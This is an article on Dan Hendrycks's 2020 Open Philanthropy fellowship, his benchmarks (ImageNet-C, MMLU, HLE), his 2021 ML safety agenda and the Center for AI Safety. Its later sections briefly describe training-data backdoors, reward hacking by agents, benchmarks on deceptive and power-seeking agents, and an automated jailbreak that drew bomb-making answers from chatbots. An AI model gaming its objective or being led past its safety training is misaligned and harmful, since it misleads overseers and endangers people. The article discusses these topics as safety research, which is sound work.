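# Open Philanthropy's 2020 AI Fellowship to Dan Hendrycks

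## The 2020 award and the fellowship programme

In May 2020 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy named Dan Hendrycks one of ten new Open Phil AI Fellows. Hendrycks was then a second-year PhD student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. The fellowship provided a stipend and covered tuition and research costs for doctoral students in machine learning. After the award, Hendrycks published MMLU, a multiple-choice test that developers used for years to compare their language models. He then completed his doctorate in 2022 and, in the same year, co-founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that he directs.

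Open Philanthropy paid for a student's time, with few conditions and probably at a fairly low price. How much credit it can take for Hendrycks's career depends partly on what it paid for, so his career alone may not be enough to call the award the fellowship's outstanding success.

Open Philanthropy advises donors on where to give. Most of the money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* entry for the 2020 class lists the award date as May 2020. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The last class of fellows dates from 2022, so the whole programme ran under the old name.

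### Hendrycks before the award

Hendrycks received a bachelor's degree from the University of Chicago in 2018 and went to Berkeley, where Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song advised him. He had already written two well-known papers with the researcher Kevin Gimpel, both in 2016.

One was GELU, an activation function, which is the formula a unit in a neural network applies to its input before passing the result on. GELU multiplies an input x by the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x, so large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged and large negative ones become nearly zero. Models that use it include BERT, Vision Transformers and GPT-3, according to *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that made him a fellow in 2023.

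The other was a baseline for out-of-distribution detection, the task of noticing that an input is unlike anything in the training data. Hendrycks (2022) writes in his dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety*, that there was little work on this problem with deep networks at the time, and that models that tried to estimate an input's probability directly did barely better than chance. He and Gimpel turned existing classification datasets into tests and found that a simpler signal, an ordinary classifier's confidence in its top answer, did better.

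At Berkeley he continued this line of work, developing Outlier Exposure with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich. The method trains a classifier on irrelevant examples and penalises it unless it spreads its confidence evenly over all possible answers. In the dissertation's example, a model trained to have low confidence on pictures of rhinos and telephones will also be less confident on emojis, even if its training data included none. He had also published ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted images, in 2019.

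By early 2020, Hendrycks was already known for his research, and anyone choosing fellows on their research record would have had plenty of his work to read.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted from its fellows

Open Philanthropy based the fellowship on the view, stated in its announcement of the 2020 class, that progress in AI might eventually change human civilization as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did. It thought the most likely result was a large improvement in human well-being, but it also saw significant risks, and it placed the fellowship under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

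Open Philanthropy gave the fellows what it called a "broad mandate" rather than commissioning particular research to address that worry. They were to consider which kinds of research would be most valuable, share ideas with like-minded students and professors, and then act in whatever way they thought most likely to improve the outcome. The announcement specified no deliverables for any of the ten awards. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), a notice for the following round, also described the fellowship as open to students interested in any research topic within AI.

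The second aim was to build a community. Open Philanthropy planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year to learn about one another's work and meet other researchers with similar interests. This is field-building, which means spending money to draw people and skills into a research area without paying for a specific result. It is hard to say how much of this happened in the first year or two of Hendrycks's award, which fell during the pandemic.

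Open Philanthropy named four selection criteria: academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale impacts of AI a central focus of research. The criteria did not include a record of work on AI safety, and most fellows did not have one. In an online discussion about scholarships for safety researchers, one participant cited the fellows as an example of early-career AI safety researchers whom funders already supported. Catherine, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI programme (and is probably the Catherine Olsson who investigated the 2020 grant with Daniel Dewey), replied that they were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". The participant then agreed to leave them out of the argument, since the case for funding them was apparently different.

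The profiles of the 2020 class support Catherine's point. Cody Coleman worked on making models cheaper to produce, Dami Choi on making neural networks faster to train, and Stanislav Fort on the science of deep learning, with applications from X-ray astrophysics to quantum computing. Several others worked on problems closer to safety. Frances Ding wanted machine learning systems to be more reliable, Leqi Liu studied how to infer what people want from how they behave, and Ethan Perez was looking for ways to train models to answer questions that people cannot. But Hendrycks's profile is the only one of the ten that contains the word "safe" or "alignment". It describes research that "aims to disentangle and concretize the components necessary for safe AI". He worked on measuring and improving how models perform in situations they were not trained for, and on building tasks to measure how well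 a model's behaviour fits human values.

That makes Hendrycks unusual among the fellows. Most were strong machine learning students whom Open Philanthropy hoped to interest in the long-run effects of AI. Hendrycks had already made that his subject before the award, so the fellowship is unlikely to have led him to it.

### What the award probably cost

Open Philanthropy chose the ten fellows in the 2020 class from more than 380 applicants, an acceptance rate of about 2.6%. It put the cost of the class at about $2.3 million over five years, an average of about $230,000 per fellow. No separate figure for Hendrycks has been found, but the standard terms allow a rough estimate.

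*Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a listing by GradFund, the Rutgers office that helps graduate students find funding, gives the terms for the round that closed on 25 October 2019. That date fits the class of May 2020. Each fellow received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 in research support, and tuition and fees every year through the fifth year of the PhD. Five years of stipend and research support would total $250,000 before tuition and fees. The class average is lower, so on the standard terms the typical fellow must have had fewer than five years of funding left.

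Hendrycks could have received at most three years of funding, since he was in the second year of his PhD in May 2020 and his fifth would have ended in 2023. He used about two, because he submitted his dissertation in spring 2022. Two years of stipend and research support come to $100,000. Tuition is uncertain because Berkeley's charges depend on a student's residency and change from year to year. If tuition was $25,000 a year, the two years cost $150,000 in total.

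A second fellowship probably brought the sum down further. Hendrycks credited two sources of support on his Berkeley web page, the Open Philanthropy award and the NSF GRFP. The latter is the Graduate Research Fellowship Program of the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic science, and it too pays a stipend and contributes to tuition. Holding both was evidently acceptable. When Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, invited applications for a later class, the call welcomed students who already had funding and who liked the programme's mission and community. What is not public is which years the NSF paid for, or whether Open Philanthropy reduced its own payments to match. The range is therefore wide:

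| Assumption | Estimated cost to Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|
| Three years, to the end of the fifth year of the PhD, with no other funding | $225,000 |
| Two years, with no other funding | $150,000 |
| Two years, with the NSF covering stipend and tuition in one of them | $85,000 |
| Two years, with the NSF covering stipend and tuition in both | $20,000 |

The top row is what Open Philanthropy might have budgeted, and it is close to the class average. The other three are guesses at what it spent. If the NSF stipend was smaller than Open Philanthropy's and Open Philanthropy topped it up, the true figure would be between these rows. A different assumption about tuition would also change the figures, though tuition would have to reach $65,000 a year before even the second row matched the class average. The award seems to have cost well under $230,000, and quite possibly under $100,000.

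The published total for the class of ten, $2.3 million, cannot settle the matter because it is best read as a budget. Open Philanthropy described it as an estimate that it might update once it knew tuition costs and exchange rates. The figure has not changed, and Good Ventures recorded the same amount.

Hendrycks's research group could also receive Open Philanthropy money through a separate grant. The funder recommended $1,111,000 over three years to Berkeley for work led by Steinhardt, who could use it to pay students working on robustness (how well a model keeps its accuracy on inputs unlike its training data), value learning and related problems. It is unknown whether any of that money went to Hendrycks, and the estimate above excludes it.

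### Five classes, and then none

The 2020 class was the third of five. The totals below are the latest from Open Philanthropy, which revised some of them after the first announcements. The last column counts the fellows whose profile used some form of the words "safe" or "align" to describe their own research, which gives only a rough idea of how the intake changed.

| Class | Fellows | Total cost | Average per fellow | Applicants | Profiles mentioning safety or alignment |
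|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | about $178,000 | more than 180 | 1 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | about $291,000 | more than 175 | 2 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 | more than 380 | 1 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | 397 | 1 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | about $167,000 | not published | 8 |

Altogether that is 40 fellows and $8.71 million. The 2020 class accounts for a quarter of the fellows and slightly more than a quarter of the money. Competition had also increased by 2020. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* announcement for 2018 reported seven fellows from more than 180 applicants, nearly 4%. In 2019 Open Philanthropy chose eight from a pool of about the same size, and by 2020 the pool had more than doubled.

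For 2021, Good Ventures recorded five fellows and $1.3 million. Open Philanthropy later revised this to four fellows and $1 million, although its announcement still lists five names. The 2018 total was revised up from the $1,135,000 that Good Ventures first recorded. The 2022 average is low partly because five of that year's eleven fellows also held grants from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, which split their funding equally with Open Philanthropy.

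Eight of the eleven fellows in the 2022 class described their work in terms of safety or alignment, compared with only one of ten in 2020, so Catherine's description of the fellows no longer fitted them well. Hendrycks would have been a typical member of this class. The announcement no longer mentioned gatherings once or twice a year, though it kept the aim of fostering a community.

The 2022 class was the last. Good Ventures dates its awards to April 2022, and Open Philanthropy's list of fellowship grants ends with them. Open Philanthropy kept funding the field, and its later grants to CAIS were far larger than anything it could have spent on Hendrycks as a student. No public explanation for the end of the fellowship has come to light. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, gave a brief reason when it suspended its own PhD fellowship, announcing on its *PhD Fellows* page that it would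 not take applications in the fall of 2026 while it reflected on the programme and reassessed its direction.

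## Two benchmarks: ImageNet-C before the award, MMLU after it

Two of Hendrycks's best-known benchmarks are ImageNet-C, which came before the fellowship, and MMLU, which came after it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. ImageNet-C tests image classifiers on damaged pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich described a first version in July 2018 in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. In March 2019 they replaced that paper with *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, in which they thanked the Future of Life Institute for a grant. The fellowship was awarded fourteen months later, so it cannot have paid for ImageNet-C.

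MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) came out in September 2020, four months after the award. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) names two fellowships in its acknowledgements, one from the NSF and "an Open Philanthropy Project Fellowship". Hendrycks also credited both on his web page. So Open Philanthropy paid for some of one author's time, and the paper had seven authors. A separate NSF award supported the research.

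*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, which introduced the ETHICS benchmark in August 2020, acknowledges the same two fellowships and credits a third funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, with paying for the dataset. It is unconfirmed whether the award played a role in two other papers from the fellowship years, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) and *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). Their later versions have no acknowledgements between the conclusion and the references.

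### How ImageNet-C works

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and test image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich took its validation images and damaged them by algorithm in 15 ways, which they sorted into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, of the kinds that come from poor light or bit errors.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
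- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type comes in five levels of severity, which makes 75 corruptions. Most work on robustness at the time dealt with adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a particular classifier. ImageNet-C instead measures average performance on the kinds of image damage that might occur in ordinary camera use. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on the 15 types, since they wanted to test how well a network performs on corruptions it has not seen before. They supplied four extra types for anyone who needed to tune a method.

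The scoring rule has to deal with the fact that some corruptions are much harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich handled this by dividing each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. For a network $f$ and a corruption $c$, let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the share of images that the network misclassifies at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

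and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better.

Suppose a network misclassifies 45%, 58%, 73%, 86% and 92% of images at the five severities of Gaussian noise. These figures add up to 354. AlexNet's average error on Gaussian noise is 88.6%, so its five figures add up to 443. The network's corruption error is therefore 354/443, or about 80%. This is also the real score of ResNet-50, a 2015 network much more accurate than AlexNet. Repeating the calculation for the other 14 corruptions and averaging all 15 results would give the network's mCE.

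That number can make a network look more robust than it is, because a network that makes fewer mistakes on clean images will usually make fewer on damaged ones too. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a second measure, relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. With the noise figures above, ResNet-50's average error rises by 46.9 points, from 23.9% on clean images to 70.8%. AlexNet's rises by 45.1 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%, so the ratio is 104%. ResNet-50 still classifies noisy images more accurately, but noise reduces its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's.

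| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4% | 117.9% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6% | 111.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell by almost half and mCE by nearly a quarter, but relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better architectures had barely changed robustness itself. But ResNeXt-101, a larger network that combines more features at each layer, lowered relative mCE to 80.1%, and training ResNet-50 on restyled images as well as ordinary ones cut its mCE to 69.3%. Removing noise from images before classifying them raised ResNet-50's mCE to 82.1%, probably because it also blurred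 fine detail in images that had no noise.

### Whether synthetic damage is a good test

Other researchers took up ImageNet-C, but some doubted that its artificial snow and blur were much like real snow and blur. *The Many Faces of Robustness*, on which Hendrycks was the lead author, addressed this doubt with a set of real blurry photographs. Every method that improved scores on ImageNet-C also improved scores on these photographs. This is decent evidence that gains on ImageNet-C carry over to real blur, though it comes from the benchmark's own creator and doesn't cover the other corruption groups.

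In the same paper, the researchers also tested a ResNet-50 on pictures of shopfronts in France. Its error rate was 56.7%, compared with 27.2% on images like those in its training data, and the training methods that worked on ImageNet-C hardly helped. The researchers recommended testing on several kinds of change at once, because no method they tried helped with all of them.

The choice of corruptions is a further problem. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) pointed out that two corruptions can overlap, meaning that networks which resist one tend to resist the other. An average over many overlapping corruptions counts much the same ability several times, so a different list of 15 might have ranked networks differently. A good mCE is still evidence of robustness to those corruptions and similar ones, but it is weaker evidence of robustness in general.

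### How MMLU works

By 2020, language models had reached roughly human scores on the standard tests of language understanding, often within a year of a test's release. Hendrycks and colleagues thought these tests missed most of what models learn from internet text, so they built a new one from exams that people have to study for. Students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The questions cover 57 subjects, such as elementary mathematics, virology, professional law, US foreign policy and moral scenarios. Each subject has at least 100 test questions.

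Every MMLU question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. One of the high school mathematics questions asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, because the list includes both ends. Questions in the professional subjects are much longer. A law question describes an encyclopedia salesman who ignores a "no trespassing" sign and is injured by an explosive charge under the driveway, and asks whether he can recover damages from the owner. Each option answers yes or no with a different legal reason.

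Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, without training it on any of the material. In the few-shot version of the test, the prompt contains the subject's name, up to five solved questions as examples, and then the new question with its answer left blank. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D coming next, and the most likely letter counts as its answer. The zero-shot version leaves out the solved examples.

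| Test-taker | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | 25.9% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 24.9% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 26.0% |
| RoBERTa | 27.9% |
| GPT-2 | 32.4% |
| Crowdworkers without special training | 34.5% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion | 48.9% |
| Experts (estimate) | 89.8% |

The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance, while the largest scored almost 19 points above it. UnifiedQA did better still with far fewer parameters, because its developers had already trained it on other question-and-answer datasets. The expert figure is a rough estimate based on the 95th percentile of real exam-takers where that was available, such as about 87% for the medical licensing exam, and on educated guesses elsewhere.

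GPT-3's accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. It scored higher on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%), though people usually learn elementary mathematics first. It could spell out the acronym for the order of operations but failed to apply it, giving 3 as the answer to (1 + 1) × 2. Professional law and moral scenarios were among its weakest subjects, and in some subjects its average confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

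### Saturation, errors and a successor

Developers soon used MMLU to show that a new model was better than its rivals. *UL2* (2022), which introduced a 20-billion-parameter model, reported a zero-shot score of 39.2%, compared with 36.9% for the best version of T0 and 27.5% for a version of T5. The largest GPT-3, roughly nine times the size of the UL2 model, had scored about 37.7% without examples less than two years earlier.

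In January 2025, Phan, Gatti and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, higher than the original estimate for experts. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the test can no longer separate the best models from one another.

Part of what remained was error in the test itself. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. More than 9% of the 5,700 questions contained errors. After weighting the results by subject size, they estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Some questions have a wrong answer key, no correct option, or more than one correct option. Others can't be answered as written, such as an econometrics question that refers to an "equation 16" it does not include.

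Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. About a third had the wrong answer marked as correct, and in one case the marked answer was to send the US army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on the full virology sample, and between 86% and 93% once Gema and colleagues removed the faulty questions. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, rose from eighth of the ten to joint first.

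If about 6.5% of the questions are faulty, a model that always gave the true answer might score only 94% or 95%, depending on how many of its answers to the faulty ones happened to match the answer key. A gap of a point or two between models above 90% therefore means very little, and the lower-scoring model could even be the better one. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues took as possible evidence that the models had memorised MMLU's answers during training.

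Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, is Hendrycks's attempt at a replacement, which CAIS built with the data company Scale AI. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. The organisers tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test, and two rounds of expert review cut these to the final set. Only 24% are multiple choice, and the rest need an exact short answer. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

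At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, while o3-mini scored 13.4% on the questions without images. Low scores were almost inevitable because the organisers had removed questions that the models of the day could answer. Phan and colleagues expected scores to rise fast and thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Developers have long since replaced the models tested at launch, and today's best models almost certainly score far higher.

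### Is this safety research?

The case for counting such work as safety research is that people must measure something before they can manage it. Hendrycks and colleagues presented MMLU as a way to find a model's blind spots, and argued that models would need to score well on law and moral scenarios to be aligned with human values. Phan and colleagues make a similar case for HLE, which they hope will give scientists and policymakers a common reference point for discussing risks and regulation.

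The case against is that a test of general ability gives developers a target. Hendrycks and colleagues expected MMLU to be an "enduring and informative goalpost". A model with a higher MMLU score is more capable but not necessarily safer.

Hendrycks later co-wrote the paper with the most useful evidence on this question, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). It tested how closely the benchmarks that researchers describe as safety tests track general capability. The team first collected the scores of several dozen language models on 12 capability benchmarks and found the single direction along which the models differed most. That direction accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models, and each model's position along it became its capabilities score. The team then compared the ranking of models on each safety benchmark with their ranking by capabilities score. A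 correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Naturally difficult photographs | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
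| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's own views back | −66.8% |

The image benchmark measures capability by accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two US college entrance exams that are supposed to test the same thing. They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability, which lets a developer present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

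Two of Hendrycks's own earlier benchmarks, ETHICS and ImageNet-A, track capability closely. Ren and colleagues used two others, MMLU and MATH, among their 12 measures of capability rather than as safety benchmarks. The ETHICS result also weakens the original argument about moral scenarios. MMLU took those questions from ETHICS, and if scores on ETHICS rise as models become more capable, developers would probably have fixed the weakness MMLU exposed in 2020 anyway. Knowing what people consider wrong is also different from avoiding it, and the two benchmarks in the table that measure how models behave give the opposite result.

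ImageNet-C has a better claim than MMLU to measure safety separately from capability. Its relative mCE subtracts clean error so that a more accurate network doesn't automatically look more robust. Ren and colleagues cite the paper as an early example of a safety metric that controlled for capability, but add that later researchers drifted towards metrics that track capability more closely.

A property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample, and ImageNet-A may well have measured something distinct from capability in older networks. Ren and colleagues define safety research as work on goals that are separable from general capability, which excludes MMLU almost by definition. Someone who thinks governments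 need to know how capable models are could accept all the paper's figures and still want MMLU to exist.

MMLU still seems to be capability research with some possible benefits for safety. Those benefits depend on people using the scores to make better decisions, whereas developers had an immediate reason to raise their scores. The harm was probably modest too, since developers already had commercial reasons to build better models and would have found other tests to compete on. Ren and colleagues also warn that people tend to label work as safety research when a well-known safety researcher produced it, which is an easy mistake to make with MMLU.

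The scoring rule matters as much as the questions, though. Ren and colleagues also scored chat models on MMLU by how well their confidence matched their accuracy (RMS calibration error), and these scores had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported GPT-3's calibration in the original MMLU paper, and Phan and colleagues reported calibration for HLE, where every model they tested at launch had an error above 70%. Calibration error is arguably a better safety measurement than accuracy, because a model that gives wrong answers with high confidence is hard to rely on however much it knows.

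## From a research agenda to the Center for AI Safety

In September 2021, a year after MMLU, Hendrycks published a research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, with his adviser Jacob Steinhardt, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. They described safety problems in machine learning (ML) that they thought researchers could work on over the next few years. Several of the first projects at CAIS closely match proposals in this paper.

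The agenda acknowledges the same two fellowships as the MMLU paper, one from Open Philanthropy and one from the NSF. But Hendrycks wrote it with three other researchers. Two of them, Schulman and Steinhardt, had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), and the four presented their list as a revised and expanded successor to it.

### The four problem areas

In this paper, robustness covers deliberate attacks as well as unusual inputs. A self-driving car, for example, has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, but ignore one on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each case is rare, and models trained on petabytes of driving data still could not handle them all. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted new tests built around rare and extreme events, including some that people find difficult.

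Monitoring means finding out what a model is doing, or could do, before it causes harm. One thing to look for is a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker plants during training. Suppose a face-recognition system controls the entrance to a building. An attacker slips doctored pictures into its training data, and the model learns to admit anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery. It treats everyone else normally, so ordinary testing would probably miss the flaw. As a remedy, the paper proposed a contest in which researchers act as both attackers and auditors, since a detector that works on existing backdoors may fail on new ones.

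Alignment research is about giving systems the right goals. People usually can't write down exactly what they want, so developers train a system to maximise a substitute, such as predicted human approval. The system may then raise its score in a way nobody wanted. In one boat-racing game, an agent earned a high score while going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.

Better optimisation can make this problem worse. A network might score 999 out of 1,000 plans accurately but give the highest score to the remaining plan, which is terrible. Someone picking at random would have a one in a thousand chance of choosing that plan, but a system that always picks the highest score would choose it every time. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommended treating the optimiser much like an attacker and regularly testing learned scoring functions for errors it could exploit.

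Systemic safety covers the conditions in which people build and use AI. The paper's main example is cybersecurity. AI systems run alongside ordinary software, which attackers can break into, and future models might let people without special skills attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to train models that find security flaws and write patches. They called the severity of the threat speculative but advised researchers to stick to clearly defensive techniques in case attackers gained an advantage.

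The areas depend on one another. A system with good goals could still do harm if an attacker took over the computer it ran on, or if an unusual event led it to pursue the wrong goal. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the areas to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes that another may cover.

### Safety as ordinary machine-learning research

Hendrycks and colleagues defined ML safety as research that makes the adoption of ML more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme ones. Most of their proposals are for familiar kinds of ML work, such as a new benchmark, training method or detector. They argued that the field had spent years getting its systems to work at all and could now expect more of them. They pointed out that engineers don't talk about "safe bridges", because everyone assumes that a bridge should be safe.

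They also argued that the work could not wait, citing a 1984 report on aircraft procurement, according to which about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. This is fairly weak evidence about AI. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, but developers replace their language models every few months and can change a lot each time. The argument works better for what carries over between models, such as training methods and researchers' habits.

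Their argument about competition is stronger. Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with a rival, and two crashes killed 346 people. Hendrycks and colleagues expected AI companies to face similar pressure, and thought lobbying and fear of falling behind other countries could obstruct regulation. If researchers had safety methods ready, companies could adopt them more cheaply and regulators could demand more.

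Hendrycks also wrote the paper this way to reach more researchers. In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, he said that the problems needed thousands of researchers, so the discussion could not stay within the small effective altruism community, which tries to do the most good with its money and time. He wanted more than a third of the ML research community to work on safety. In a later post that he co-wrote, Hendrycks explained that much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The post revisited many of the same areas, with existential risk as the explicit reason for working on them.

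This seems a sensible way to recruit people. But a researcher who doesn't share the underlying worry can take a problem from the list and solve it in whatever way earns the best score, which may simply mean building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues' later findings on safetywashing suggest this is a real danger.

### How CAIS took up the agenda

Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) with Oliver Zhang in 2022. CAIS named only Hendrycks as founder on an early *About Us* page and listed fourteen employees and collaborators. It described itself as a nonprofit that did its own research and tried to interest other ML researchers in safety, which is roughly what the 2021 paper had called for.

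The paper's proposals often closely resemble the Center for AI Safety's projects. The table shows them side by side, with projects taken from the center's *CAIS Field Building* page and *AISN #28* (2023), a newsletter that reviewed the year's work.

| Proposal in 2021 | CAIS project |
|---|---|
| Study attacks that people can see, or whose form defenders don't know in advance | Three prizes for papers on such attacks at ECCV 2022, a computer vision conference |
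| Run contests between people who plant backdoors and people who look for them | Trojan Detection Competition at NeurIPS, a leading ML conference, in 2022 and 2023 |
| Build environments that show how agents trade off values | MACHIAVELLI (2023), which scores agents on deception, rule-following and power-seeking |
| Make models state only what they believe | Representation Engineering (2023), which altered a model's internal workings to make it lie or be honest |

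The prize announcement described the attacks in almost the same words as the paper. The second Trojan competition attracted more than 125 teams and over 3,400 submissions. CAIS also worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University on an automated way to bypass the safety training of chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude, and obtain answers such as bomb-making instructions. This continued the paper's work on deliberate attacks, but the targets were now products that millions of people used.

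Systemic safety got less attention. The early projects on these pages include nothing on using ML to patch software or forecast events, the two subjects the paper had proposed under that heading. CAIS did advise governments, but that is policy work, which the paper had mostly left to others.

CAIS built a course, Intro to ML Safety, in the summer of 2022. About 100 students, researchers and engineers took part in its two online cohorts in 2023. CAIS also offered $2,000 scholarships to undergraduates and master's students who found a mentor for safety research. These numbers are useful for a new organisation but tiny compared with a third of all ML researchers.

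The largest piece of infrastructure was a compute cluster, a group of powerful computers that CAIS opened to safety researchers for free in February 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page lists 80 A100s, Nvidia chips widely used to train AI models. By November 2023, about 200 people had used it for 63 projects and produced 32 papers. One paper described the "reversal curse", in which a language model that learns "A is B" fails to learn that "B is A".

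CAIS surveyed the labs that used the cluster. Of those that replied, 70% said their project would have been impossible at its current scale without the cluster, and the other 30% called it a significant help. The survey may overstate the effect, because researchers have a reason to praise a free service and the review gives only percentages. But academics often can't afford to run large models, so it is plausible that many of these projects would otherwise have been smaller or slower.

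CAIS moved further from the original plan of recruiting ML researchers when it hosted a dozen philosophers for a seven-month fellowship. They wrote 21 papers on subjects such as power-seeking AI and the moral status of AI systems. The fellowship was partly consistent with the 2021 paper, which argued that ML methods could not settle which values a system should pursue and that philosophers would have to help.

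CAIS also adopted a rule that addresses the weakness in the 2021 strategy. According to its *Research Projects* page, CAIS does not pursue research that makes models safer by making them more capable in general. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't break this rule, since a test doesn't improve any model by itself, but it doesn't fit the rule's purpose very well.

### The statement on extinction risk

In May 2023 CAIS published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. TIME counted more than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders among the signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were building some of the most capable AI systems. Reuters covered the statement on 30 May (Mukherjee, 2023, *Top AI CEOs, experts raise 'risk of extinction'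 from AI*), and the New York Times put it on the front page.

Less than two years earlier, Hendrycks had avoided fully discussing existential risk to keep an academic audience. Now he was asking academics to sign a sentence containing the word "extinction", and hundreds did. The sentence proposed no law, limit or research programme, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed about these to sign.

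Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded to the statement by saying that the government was looking at the matter "very carefully". A reporter asked the White House press secretary about it, and the president of the European Commission quoted it in full in her State of the Union address. In its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety concluded that the statement had significantly affected the thinking of leaders in the United States and Britain, and had made extinction risk an acceptable subject for public debate.

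The second claim is easier to accept than the first. After May 2023, a politician or journalist who raised the subject could point to the heads of the leading AI companies. But a leader's reply to a question doesn't show that policy changed, and leaders had other reasons to think about AI that spring, when ChatGPT was six months old and GPT-4 had just come out. CAIS later advised the British government's AI task force on the science programme for its AI Safety Summit that year, so it had some influence on officials beyond the statement.

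### Who paid for CAIS

Open Philanthropy made four grants to CAIS in less than a year:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness and prizes at NeurIPS 2022 |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | General support, as an exit grant |
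| Total | $12,485,288 | |

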